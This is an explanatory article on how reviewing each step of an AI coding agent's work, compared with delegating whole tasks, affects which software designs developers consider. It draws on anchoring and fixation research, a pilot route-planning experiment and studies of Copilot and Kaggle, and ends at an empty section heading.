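# Human-in-the-loop and delegated coding with AI agents: how the way of working shapes which designs a developer considers

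## Reviewing each step or delegating the whole task

A coding agent is a program built around a language model that repeatedly reads files, edits code and runs commands until it marks the task as done. Developers use these agents in two main ways. In human-in-the-loop coding, they work one short step at a time, prompting the agent, then reviewing and correcting its proposal before moving on. In delegated coding, they hand over a whole task and judge the finished result. Most software problems have several workable designs that differ in more than detail. The way of working affects which of these designs a developer sees, who proposes them and when, though comparisons between the two usually concern speed and mistakes.

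A language model takes in text and returns text; it cannot open a file by itself. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How coding agents work*, describes an agent as a harness around the model, ordinary software that sends the model standing instructions and a list of tools, such as one for running terminal commands. When the model's output contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text. It then sends the whole text back, because the model keeps nothing between calls. A basic version takes a few dozen lines of code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), which presents a small open-source agent called Ark for teaching and research, found that a minimal implementation preserves the core principles of commercial agents.

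On a programming task, the cycle is roughly the one Willison (2025) describes. The agent writes code, runs it, inspects the result, edits the code if there are errors and tries again, until it gets stuck or reaches a "loosely defined" point of being done. A skilled person then reviews the work and prompts again. Feedback within this cycle is mostly errors. A working design that suits users less well than another produces no errors, so the cycle can end without anything drawing attention to the shortcoming.

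The same product often supports both ways of working. Lau and Guo (2025) examined 90 AI coding assistants in *The Design Space of LLM-Based AI Coding Assistants* and described a shift from autocomplete (2021–2022) to chat (2023–2024) and then to agents. Users can approve each action an agent takes or let it run on its own.

### One export feature, built twice

Suppose a web application keeps sales records for its customers, and the largest customers cannot download their annual report. Assembling it takes several minutes and the browser gives up. At least four designs would work:

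- **Build the report while the user waits**, sending rows as the database yields them. This needs the least new code, but the download fails if the user closes the tab.
- **Run a background job and email a link.** This copes with almost any size. It needs a queue, a worker process, file storage and working email.
- **Precompute the reports every night.** The download starts at once, and failures happen while no customer is watching. The figures may be a day old, and the system builds many reports that nobody opens.
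- **Let users query the data directly**, through filters on a page or a read-only connection. Some customers may then not need the huge file at all, though the team has to think harder about access rights and database load.

The best choice depends on whether yesterday's figures are good enough for the customers, whether they all want the same report, and what they do with the file.

In the human-in-the-loop version, the developer asks the agent to stop large exports from failing. The agent reads the code, finds that the application already sends its welcome emails through a queue, and proposes a background job. The developer asks what happens if the worker dies halfway, and the agent adds retries. A retried job might email the customer twice, so they next add a check for whether the export has already finished. They rename `ReportJob` to `AnnualExportJob` because the original name is vague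 in an application full of reports. They also decide that the link to the file should expire and that only the person who requested the file should be able to open it.

After five rounds, the code is much better than the first draft and the developer knows it well. Nothing went wrong in any single round, but each question arose from the code on the screen, which was a background job. Nobody asked whether customers would accept yesterday's figures, so nightly precomputation never came up.

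In the delegated version, the developer writes a paragraph about the failing downloads, asks for a tested solution and comes back later to a dozen changed files, including the job, an email template, storage settings and passing tests. The agent made the same choice here, probably early on, and every file depends on it. The agent may mention in its summary that exports now run in the background, but the developer is likely to read this as a description of the feature rather than a decision that could have been made differently. Rejecting the design at this point means throwing away something that works. One advantage of delegation is that the developer, who has not spent five rounds on retries and names, may look at the whole design as a customer would and ask why it involves an email.

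Passing tests would not show whether the background job is the right design. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of the architectural notes that projects keep for their agents, cites evidence that tests reveal little about whether a change respects design constraints. It also cites an argument by Konrad and colleagues that agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews. Unreviewed decisions are not necessarily bad. The paper also cites Larsen and Moghaddam, who found no change in the number of architectural "smells", or symptoms of poor structure, after Java projects adopted agents. The background job may well be the right choice, but the developer can't know that because they haven't compared it with any alternative.

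Catching an error in a proposed design, understanding that design and considering another one are easy to confuse. A developer can notice the duplicate email and explain why the job checks for a finished export without ever weighing the job against a nightly schedule. The three are probably connected, though. Willison (2026) reports a talk by Geoffrey Litt on the need to "understand to participate", which means grasping what an agent is building well enough to keep contributing to it. This takes "a rich set of concepts in your mind". A developer who understands queues, schedules and database load can use that knowledge to come up with other designs, but may not do so, as the five rounds of review illustrate.

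### In, on and outside the loop

*Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, by Kief Morris (2026), a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, divides the ways of working more finely. Morris starts from two loops. The "why loop" is the cycle of turning an idea into working software, looking at the outcome and revising the idea. The "how loop" produces everything needed along the way, such as code, tests and technical designs. It contains smaller loops, from a whole feature on the outside to individual pieces of code at the centre.

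People outside the loop run only the why loop and leave the how loop to agents, which is what "vibe coding" usually means. People in the loop act as gatekeepers and may inspect every line. People on the loop build and maintain the specifications, quality checks and guidance that steer the agent. Morris calls these the harness, a wider use of the word than Willison's. When developers dislike a result, those in the loop fix it or have the agent fix it, while those on the loop change the harness that produced it.

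With the duplicate email, a developer in the loop would fix only that job. A developer on the loop would add a standing rule that any job that sends email must be safe to run twice, and a test to enforce it. Someone outside the loop would hear from annoyed customers and pass the complaint to the agent.

Morris favours working "on the loop", where developers improve the harness (the specifications, checks and guidance that direct the agents) instead of inspecting each output. Agents generate code faster than people can inspect it, so a person who reviews every change becomes a bottleneck. Leaving agents to decide alone how the software is built also has a drawback, since they work faster and make fewer fruitless attempts in a cleanly structured codebase. In a further step, agents start to improve the harness under human direction.

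None of these positions suits the choice between the four export designs well. The choice belongs to the how loop, because customers care about getting their figures, not about queues. But the facts that decide it, such as whether yesterday's figures will do, belong to the why loop. A developer outside the loop may know those facts but never learn that there is a choice to make, while a developer at the centre is occupied with details such as retry code. The choice is most likely to come up somewhere between the two, before much code exists. Some agents offer a plan mode for this, in which the agent writes a plan for approval before it changes anything.

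In practice, developers combine close review with delegation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that the autonomy people gave their agents depended far more on the developer than on the kind of activity. Of the developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often let at least one kind of agent action pass without checking it closely. When developers intervened, they mostly corrected misunderstood tasks and seldom had to stop risky actions. Much of their intervention therefore already concerns what the agent is trying to build, although correcting a misunderstanding is different from asking for a second design.

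All 13 developers observed for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) kept some control over the implementation. Three of them, working on unfamiliar tasks, specified requirements and let the agent lead the implementation. They did not necessarily read its code, but they watched its decisions and the program's output. Two of the three still made design decisions during this delegated work by refusing software libraries that the agent tried to install.

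### Anchoring, framing and fixation

The worry about an agent's first proposal draws on three older findings about human judgement.

Anchoring is the pull of a first value or proposal on later judgements, even when it is uninformative or wrong. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen a 10 and 45 among those who had seen a 65. Rewards for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished thinking. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. Their median estimate was 2,250 when the product was written as 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1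 and 512 when it was written from 1 upwards.

A framing effect is a change in people's choices caused by different wording of the same content. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) described a disease that would kill 600 people and asked 152 respondents to choose between two programmes. 72% chose to save 200 people for certain, and 28% chose a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. When the descriptions counted deaths instead of lives saved, most respondents chose the gamble. A request about "slow exports" and one about "customers who need their annual figures" can describe the same problem but may lead to different designs.

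Design fixation, the closest match to the export example, means sticking to features of an example or a first idea while other workable ideas go unexplored. Jansson and Smith introduced the term in 1991 for "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer produces. *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?* (Crilly and Cardoso, 2017) summarises the experiments. Student designers worked alone on a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a disposable spill-proof coffee cup, and some of them received a picture of an existing solution. The coffee-cup brief, reprinted in cmudrc's *Disposable Spill-Proof Coffee Cup*, ruled out straws and mouthpieces. The pictured solutions had deliberate faults, such as features that contradicted the brief. Students who had seen a picture tended to repeat its features, even after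 instructions to avoid them.

Fixation could be measured because the examples contained faults. Borrowing a good feature from an example is often sound design, as Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) point out in *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods*, so a researcher who counted every similarity as fixation would overestimate it. A copied fault is clearer evidence because there is no good design reason to copy it. The findings come mostly from industrial and mechanical design, and Crilly and Cardoso list only a few exceptions in software. A developer who has just seen a proposed background job is in a similar position to a student who has just seen a picture of a cup, but the effect may not be the same size.

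### What anchoring does to software developers

Anchoring, unlike fixation, is well supported by experiments in software work. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) gave master's students three Java methods, each shown with a fake score for how hard the code was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Students were randomly assigned to see either a 4 on every method or an 8 on every method, and the code was the same for both groups. They worked out what each method would return for five inputs, then rated its difficulty on the same scale.

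The 43 students in the analysis could give up to 30 points in total across the three methods. The group that saw fake scores of 4 gave 15.40 on average, and the group that saw 8s gave 20.83. The difference is 1.29 standard deviations (d = 1.29), where 0.8 counts as large, though in a sample this small the plausible range runs from 0.61 to 1.97. The fake scores had no detectable effect on how quickly and correctly the students answered questions about the code. A developer who passes every test of understanding may therefore still have taken an opinion about the code from somebody else.

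Anchoring also affects professional developers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen asked 410 developers from 15 companies in seven countries to estimate their own productivity on their last project. Before estimating, some had to answer whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour, and the others whether they had written fewer than 200. The anchor had an effect of about 1.2 standard deviations, even though the developers had done the work themselves.

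Of the 410 participants, 118 had just attended a two- to three-hour workshop on biases in judgement, including anchoring. The workshop lowered the median estimate under the high anchor from 100 lines per hour to 30, while the median under the low anchor was 10 with or without it. This reduced the gap between the anchors from tenfold to threefold. The spread of the estimates also fell by about two thirds. The workshop's own effect on the estimates was medium to large (d = 0.72).

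This result is encouraging, but the researchers did not assign developers to the workshop at random, as they did with the anchors. The untrained developers came from an earlier series of experiments, and estimates differed so much between countries that the researchers left three of the seven countries out of the workshop comparison. They also tested developers immediately after the workshop, and the effect may fade. Developers seem unlikely to notice the problem on their own. Shepperd and colleagues describe earlier work in which professionals whose time estimates had shifted towards a customer's uninformed expectation either denied any influence or admitted only a little.

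Neither experiment shows that a proposal narrows the set of designs a developer considers. Both asked for a number, and participants already knew the range of possible answers. A developer who says 30 lines per hour knows that 10 and 100 are also possible, so the anchor changed only which answer they chose. Designs don't lie on a scale like this, and a developer who has never thought of a nightly schedule cannot adjust towards it from a background job. Either effect can also occur without the other. Someone might list all four export designs but rate the agent's proposal too generously, which is anchoring without narrowing, or they might judge the background job fairly but have thought of nothing else. To demonstrate narrowing, a researcher has to count the options people weigh, with and without an early proposal.

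Research on anchoring gives some reason to expect a connection. Shepperd and colleagues list three overlapping explanations of anchoring: people give weight to what others tell them, they start from the given value and adjust too little, and the value makes related experience easier to recall. If the third also applies to designs, a proposed background job would make queues and workers easier to recall, but not nightly schedules. Wyrich and colleagues mention an older experiment that is a bit closer to design work. People who modified an existing database query finished faster than people who wrote one from scratch, but their queries were less accurate and they were more overconfident about them. This result still concerns errors within one approach rather than which approaches people consider.

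### The narrowing hypothesis and its rival

The claim that an agent narrows the range of designs a developer considers is best treated as a hypothesis with three parts: the model produces few design options, often just one; the developer stays close to those options; and an early proposal narrows the range more than a late one. Any of these could be false even if the other two are true.

There is evidence that agents are themselves prone to something like fixation. *When Context Hurts* (2026) examined groups of AI agents exploring designs with and without material from earlier work, and found that agents given finished code adopted it instead of weighing alternatives. Their scores fell on nine of ten design tasks, four times by a statistically significant margin. The exception was a rate limiter, a component that caps how often users may call a service, where the score rose from 0.033 to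 0.367. Notes on what *not* to do raised that score even more and did no significant harm on the other tasks. The agent in the export example may also have adopted what it found, since the queue for welcome emails was already in the codebase. However, these results are about models and don't show what a developer does with an agent's proposal.

Jansson and Smith's finding that people stay close to an example has broad support. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) pooled 43 design studies in *Fixation or inspiration?* and found that people who saw examples produced more ideas related to those examples and covered fewer categories of idea.

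*Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation* (Perttula and Liikkanen, 2006) tests the timing more directly. Half the participants saw examples before they began, and half saw them twenty minutes in. Those who saw them at the start explored significantly fewer kinds of solution. Perttula and Liikkanen doubt that unconscious copying is the whole explanation. People tend to think of common solutions first, so if the examples already contain them, participants have fewer easy ideas left to add. On this account, some of the apparent narrowing arises because the examples had already supplied ideas the participants would have thought of themselves. A developer who would have thought of the background job anyway loses little when the agent mentions it first, provided they keep looking. A developer who works alone for twenty minutes first is sure to do some of that looking, but one who gets a proposal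 within seconds may not do any.

The rival view is that an agent widens the range of designs developers consider by showing them options they would not have thought of. Good evidence supports this view, some of it from the same studies. Sio and colleagues found that examples made people's ideas more novel, and that ideas which copied more from the examples tended to be of higher quality. A single, uncommon example helped most. According to Howard and colleagues' summary of *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design* (Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues, 2011), an example that added an original element led to more original ideas than no example did, while one that only added detail to a familiar product led to fewer and less creative ideas.

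Developers may also get stuck on their own first idea when they work without an agent, a possibility the narrowing hypothesis tends to leave out. The University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas* (2020) describes a study in which about 120 students designed coffee cups and bicycle racks. Half saw an example solution first, and half began with a design of their own. The students without an example produced more concepts, but these stayed closer to their own first idea than the other group's concepts did to the example. A developer who has built background jobs for ten years may therefore be more stuck working alone than working with an agent.

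The effect of an agent's proposals therefore depends largely on how ordinary they are. If the agent proposes what most developers would have thought of first, before the developer has thought about the problem, the evidence on examples suggests that the developer will consider a narrower range of designs. A less obvious proposal, such as responding to a request for a faster export by asking whether customers could query the data themselves, helps the developer and may be more useful early than late.

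## Airline pilots and a computer that suggests a route first

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how computer-generated plans affect which routes a pilot explores and how the pilot judges them. They asked 30 professional airline pilots to reroute flights around bad weather. A computer proposed complete solutions, and the pilots had to decide whether to use them. This put the pilots closer to the position of a developer with a coding agent than the people in most of the experiments on examples and anchors, who were given a picture or a number and then left to work alone.

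A flight plan lists the waypoints an aircraft will pass, the airways between them and the altitudes. If a storm develops on the way, the crew needs another route that is safe and doesn't waste much time or fuel. One of the test system's two screens showed a map with the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead, and the other compared arrival time, remaining fuel and distance for up to four routes.

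The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking on one waypoint after another, and the computer filled in details such as fuel use and recommended altitudes. The on-request version added a tool for setting limits on turbulence and precipitation and asking for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the pilot opened a case. The computer calculated this route to avoid all turbulence and precipitation.

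Every pilot made the final decision. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report by Smith, McCoy and colleagues on the same experiment, reproduces the instructions, which told the automatic group that they could accept the suggestion, keep the original plan or develop their own. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. They thought aloud as they worked through four cases, which all of them saw in the same order.

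The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the route or direction that the computer suggested, and how many explored more than one direction, such as both north and south of a storm. A pilot counted as exploring a direction if they had a flight plan for it on the screen.

| Case | Pilots who | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | took the computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
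| 1 | explored more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | went north, as the computer suggested | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | explored more than one direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | took the computer's poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | explored more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | went north, as the computer suggested | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | explored more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |

### Two cases with good suggestions

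In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms too tall to fly over blocked the way from Portland to Northbrook. All 30 pilots went north, but by different routes. Nearly all of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took it, while six of the ten sketchers stayed further from the storm. None of the 20 plotted a southern route for comparison.

Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to what each version required pilots to look at. Sketchers built their routes one leg at a time. At one waypoint north of the storm, they had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or keep going, so they zoomed in on that part of the map. They saw that the shorter leg passed close to the forecast storm and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. One talked about what would happen "if the system moved further north". Of the 20 pilots with a route generator, 18 looked at the finished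 route on the national map and concluded that it was fine. Half of the automatic group never displayed the airways.

The researchers had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not realised this would matter in Case 1. They write that they "unintentionally mimicked the behavior" of the automatic group by not considering what an uncertain forecast would mean for this storm.

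The lack of exploration did no harm here, because the computer's route was reasonable. Two sketchers, by contrast, left the original route at a later waypoint than they should have and used more fuel.

The computer was more useful in Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet with storms straight ahead. The southern storm cell looked smaller, which made a southern route tempting, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Of the 20 pilots with a route generator, 19 chose a northern route. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose a southern one, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel.

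The sketchers made this mistake even though they tended to explore more. Eight of them plotted routes on both sides of the storm, so at least two of the four who went south must also have plotted a northern route. Three sketchers never opened the wind display and did not realise that the southern route had strong headwinds. In the export example, a developer could likewise list all four designs and still choose badly if they didn't find out whether customers need today's figures.

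### The poor suggestion in Case 3

Case 3 was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with storms scattered over a large area. Some storms reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The pilots could go east or west, and both directions had problems.

The computer suggested a western route if the pilot's limits allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, and an eastern one if they allowed neither, as in the automatic version. The eastern route ran between two severe storm cells that could grow and merge, and it passed very close to the forecast position of an intense cell. It met the limits only because the program treated the forecast as certain. Engineers call this kind of weakness brittleness, meaning that a system works in the situations its designers planned for but can fail badly in others. Layton and colleagues chose the case because the suggestion would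 be poor, though they based the weather on real data.

One pilot in the sketching group, three in the on-request group and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route. Smith and colleagues conclude that the automatic version "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan as the sketching version, which is a strong claim to base on four pilots against one. Neither report gives a significance test for the difference. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives p = 0.30, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 30% of the time if the version made no difference.

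More surprisingly, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored more than one direction, compared with five sketchers and three pilots in the on-request group, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.022). The comparison slightly favors the automatic group, because the computer had already plotted one direction for them and they needed to add only one more to count as exploring more than one. Even so, at least three of the four who accepted the poor route had also plotted another direction.

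One of these pilots' actions and comments show how this could happen. He compared the suggested route with the original plan before he looked at any weather. He then sketched a western route, but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence on the last third of the flight, and took the eastern one. Afterwards, though, he told the researchers that he would prefer to go west.

Several pilots in the automatic group reasoned in much the same way. They considered the alternative but examined it more harshly than the computer's route. They rejected it because of a single fault and returned to the computer's route by default, without asking what would happen on the eastern route if the forecast was wrong.

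Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance", which implies blind acceptance, too shallow an explanation. Most of the pilots had plotted an alternative route. The early suggestion seems to have affected how they judged the routes, in particular by making them think less about uncertainty.

Sketching did not reliably keep pilots from choosing the worse route either. The only sketcher who chose the eastern route did so without a suggestion from the computer. At each waypoint he picked the leg that led away from the nearest storm, and these choices took him between the two severe cells. He never compared the whole eastern route with the whole western one, and he too said afterwards that west was clearly better. His method resembles the five rounds of review in the export example.

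Other sketchers had trouble finding a good route. Two made six attempts before they settled on one. Another flew all the way around the eastern side of the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. But a pilot in the on-request group who received the poor eastern route then sketched two western ones, spent a long time comparing them with the weather, and chose one of the two.

Case 4 was a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans with a single storm near Dallas. The northern route was shorter but broke pilots' common rule of passing upwind of a thunderstorm. The southern route took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel. Slightly more pilots in the automatic group chose the northern route, but the difference was not significant. Some pilots preferred to save fuel and others to keep clear of the storm, and Layton and colleagues found no objective way to tell who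 was right. They conclude that people need tools for developing their own alternatives even when the computer makes suggestions.

Every route the pilots chose in Cases 1, 2 and 4 was acceptable, and the pilots liked the system. One said, "It's like delegating responsibility."

### Dispatchers and later flight-planning tools

Airline dispatchers plan flights from the ground and help crews change their routes. Layton, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (1993). Smith, McCoy and Layton then analysed the pilots and dispatchers together in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (1997).

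Smith, McCoy and Layton concluded that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how the person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives. The effect on assessment matters because pilots assess the situation before they compare routes, so a pilot who has taken the forecast at face value will compare every route on that basis. The researchers also found that when the computer's recommendation is poor, an early suggestion can strongly influence the person to make a poor decision.

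The joint analysis reuses the same 30 pilots, so it is not a second independent confirmation. The dispatchers make the finding more general because they do a different job, but they used the same software.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) also question a common remedy for brittleness, which is to keep a person in the loop and rely on their expertise for the final decision. They write that a system can be brittle because its designers failed to foresee a situation, deliberately used a simplified model to save time or money, misjudged how the system would behave, or made a mistake when building it. A person can make up for these problems only if they notice them, and an early suggestion from the computer may make that less likely.

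*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares two kinds of support for pilots. One recommends a decision during an emergency, which pushes the pilot to reason backwards from the recommendation. The other helps pilots evaluate their surroundings throughout the flight and makes no recommendations, to avoid biasing them. A coding agent could similarly report how large the exports are, how often the data changes and which background services the application already has before it proposes a design.

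Professionals do turn down many suggestions in everyday work. Aerospace America reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from Flyways, a route-planning system, during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. The software now alerts dispatchers to possible improvements while they are already planning a route, so they can compare each suggestion with their own plan. This may make suggestions easier to reject, but the trial had no comparison group that received suggestions before planning. The acceptance rate also doesn't show whether the dispatchers rejected the right suggestions.

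### How far the results apply to software design

Each version of the flight-planning system has a rough counterpart in coding. A developer who decides to use a background job and asks the agent to write it is like someone using the sketching version, since the computer only fills in the details. Asking for the simplest design that handles a million rows is like using the on-request version. An agent that reads a bug report and immediately proposes a solution is like the automatic version.

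All 30 pilots were in the loop and had the final say, so this cannot explain the differences between the groups. Human-in-the-loop coding may therefore not be enough by itself to keep a developer open to other designs. Two developers who both approve every step may still consider different designs, depending on whether the developer or the agent made the first proposal.

The experiment gives weaker evidence about the exact timing of a proposal. The fairest test compares the on-request and automatic groups, because both could get routes from the computer but only the automatic group received a suggestion without asking. Their final choices were similar in all four cases. In Case 3, for example, three pilots in one group and four in the other took the poor route. The larger differences in Cases 1 and 2 were between these two groups and the sketchers, who had no route generator.

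One likely reason is that pilots who could ask for a route often did so after a brief look at the weather, so they also saw the computer's suggestion early. A developer who asks an agent for a design in the first minute may therefore gain little over one who receives a design unprompted. The experiment had no group that had to work out a route before seeing the computer's, so it cannot show how much a longer delay would help.

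The results also only partly support the idea that early proposals narrow the range of options people consider. In case 1, no pilot with a route generator plotted a second direction, but in case 3, the automatic group explored the most. The problem in case 3 was that pilots did not compare the options equally. Similarly, a developer in the export example might consider nightly reports, reject them because the figures would be a day old, and go back to the agent's background job without asking what happens when the queue fails.

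Routes are much easier to compare than software designs. The pilots could see on a map that a storm had two sides, and the system calculated time, fuel and distance for every route they plotted. A developer has no such map of the possible designs and can't easily measure how difficult a queue will be to maintain in two years. Early proposals might therefore narrow the options a developer considers more than they narrowed the pilots' options, although this experiment cannot confirm it. However, a developer has the advantage of being able to question the agent about its proposal and get a second design within minutes.

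The researchers also chose the poor suggestion themselves, so Case 3 shows what can happen when a computer is wrong but not how often it will be. If most suggestions are like the one in Case 2, pilots may be better off with them overall. The order of the cases could also have mattered, because the automatic group had seen two good suggestions before Case 3 and had some reason to trust a third. A developer whose agent has chosen well all week has a similar reason to trust its next choice.

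Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer show the best route in each direction, such as one north of a storm and one south, so that the pilot has to look at the data to choose. They did not test this, and they warn that people may fixate on the routes they are shown and miss a better one. Similarly, an agent that offered a choice between streaming the export and running a background job would give the developer two designs to compare, but the developer might still not think of preparing the report overnight.

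## Programmers working with AI suggestions on screen

The evidence on early proposals so far comes mainly from design students and pilots. Evidence from programmers is more recent and mostly from small studies. Some researchers compared what people write with and without a language model, and others watched developers work and noted where their judgement seemed to go wrong. Most of this research is about whether developers stay close to what a model proposes, and very little is about how many designs they consider.

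### Naming things with GitHub Copilot

*Predictability of identifier naming with Copilot* (Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell, 2024) tested whether suggestions from GitHub Copilot change the names programmers give to parts of their code. Copilot was then a completion tool that displayed a possible continuation of the code at the cursor, which the programmer could insert by pressing a key. Today's agents do far more, so the experiment is dated, but it separates the effect of seeing a suggestion from the effect of being able to accept it easily.

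Twelve computer science undergraduates wrote Java interfaces, which list the operations that part of a program offers without the code that carries them out. The three tasks concerned reading, checking and writing data; game characters that move around a grid; and user settings for a program that was getting a graphical interface. The researchers described the tasks in a roundabout way so that participants could not copy names from the descriptions. They asked participants to keep the code readable and maintainable, but did not draw attention to names.

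Each participant did one task with Copilot on, one with Copilot off and one in a view-only condition, where suggestions appeared but the keys for inserting them did not work. The view-only condition controlled for the convenience of inserting a name with one key, because participants had to type the name whether it was Copilot's or their own.

The researchers measured predictability with entropy, which is higher when the name a participant chose is harder to guess. Entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the names chosen, where *p* is the share of participants who chose a particular name. Four participants did each task in each condition, so entropy was 0 bits if they all chose the same name, 1 bit if they split evenly between two names and 2 bits if they all chose different ones. In the paper's worked example, participants name an interface that reads and writes data. In both the Copilot-on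 and view-only conditions, all four names are `DataSource`. With Copilot off, they are `Datum`, `GetAndSet`, `Manipulator` and `QueryData`.

With Copilot off, entropy was on average 1.04 bits higher than with it on (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.19) and 0.90 bits higher than in the view-only condition (0.69 to 1.09). Both differences are large, given that the maximum is 2 bits. At least three of the four participants chose the same name for more than two thirds of the items when they could see suggestions. Without suggestions, more than 90% of the items received at least three different names.

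The difference between the two conditions with suggestions was only 0.15 bits and could be due to chance. Most of the effect therefore came from seeing the suggestion, and having to type it out made little difference. If suggested designs influence developers the way suggested names do, a developer who reads an agent's proposal and then writes the code by hand may stay nearly as close to the proposal as one who accepts it.

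Participants changed the name Copilot suggested about 11% of the time when they could insert it and 20% of the time when they had to type it. With Copilot off, they changed the name they first typed 26% of the time. Three participants felt they could have improved on Copilot's names but that "it just wasn't worth the effort". One of them, who cared a lot about naming, described "fighting to break free" of the suggestions.

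Predictable names are not necessarily worse. One of the researchers informally assessed how much the names conveyed and found more very good and very bad names with Copilot off. For a character that moves one square at a time, most participants with Copilot on chose `Movable`, which is reasonable but leaves out the one-square limit. With Copilot off, the names ranged from `Move`, which sounds like a command, to `TakesSingleStep`.

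Suggestions may influence people less when they have thought of a name first, though the evidence is slight. Participants sometimes thought of a name for an interface while reading the task, before Copilot had suggested anything, but rarely did so for the operations inside it. With Copilot on, interface names were 0.39 bits less predictable than operation names, which would fit this idea, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.06).

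Entropy measures how much names vary across people, not how many names each person considers. Four participants who each typed the first name that came to mind would produce an entropy of 2 bits if all four names differed. Lee and colleagues could not observe names participants considered and dropped before typing. A name is also easy to change later, whereas replacing a background job with a nightly schedule means rewriting much of the feature.

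### Similar names, different approaches

AI may also affect the names and designs in programs differently. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, analysed 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 machine-learning contests on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Everyone in a contest works on the same problem, which makes their programs easy to compare. Burtch used one measure that detects shared wording and another that detects similar approaches even when the names differ. He checked that the measures could separate wording from approach by testing them on artificial programs that combined five approaches with five naming styles.

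After the release of ChatGPT, programs within the same contest became steadily more alike in wording, but the variety of their approaches did not change significantly. The results were similar for contestants who had taken part before ChatGPT, so an influx of newcomers does not explain them. Variable names and routine code for loading data converged the most, while the machine-learning algorithms contestants used did not converge.

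Burtch's explanation is that contestants tell the model which algorithm to use and leave the details to it. If this is right, variety survives in the choices people make themselves. A developer who asks an agent for a background job with retries has chosen the design, while one who asks it to stop large exports from failing has left that choice to the agent. Burtch expects approaches to become more alike when people leave those to the model too.

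Kaggle may be an unusually favourable setting for variety, because its leaderboards reward contestants for finding something others have missed. Contests with more AI-written comments also had slightly more similar approaches on one of Burtch's two indicators of variety, but not on the other.

### How researchers labelled the actions of 14 developers

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) studied how individual developers make decisions while working with a language model. They watched seven students and seven professionals for an hour each over video calls. Participants worked on personal or open-source projects with a model of their choice and said what they were thinking as they worked. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed them about what they had done and why.

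The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, each a step towards a single goal, such as reading an error message, editing code, running the program or sending a prompt. Of these, 808 involved a language model.

To label biased actions, the researchers collected 239 biases from Wikipedia and an earlier review of software research, then worked with a cognitive psychologist to pick the 90 relevant to work with a language model. They sorted these into 15 categories. Researchers then reviewed what the participant had done and said in each session, and discussed the labels until they agreed. One participant copied styling code from ChatGPT although he was "not sure" it would work, and it broke his page. The researchers labelled this as instant gratification, a preference for quick results even if they cause problems later. This category was the most common among model-related actions.

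They also recorded reversed actions, which participants later had to undo, redo or discard. A reversal suggests a wrong turn, and observers can recognise a reversal without guessing what the participant was thinking.

The researchers found at least one bias in 456 of the 808 model-related actions (56.4%), compared with 43.7% of the other 1,205 actions, a figure calculated from their counts. (The paper's abstract describes 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved a model, but that share is 46.4%.) Some of the gap could come from the bias categories. The "suggester preference" category covers trusting advice because it comes from an automated source, which is most likely to happen when someone is using a model. But the gap remained when the researchers labelled the same actions with an older set of ten categories from before language models. They found bias in 53.7% of model-related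 actions and 42.7% of the rest.

The gap does not show that the model caused the bias, because participants chose when to use it and may have done so when they were stuck or impatient. Zhou and colleagues saw more biased interactions in the heaviest development work. They also knew which actions involved a model when they labelled them. Some of what they labelled as bias may have been a sensible shortcut, since someone who accepts code without reading it closely may know that a test will catch any mistake.

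### Fixation and preference for one's own work

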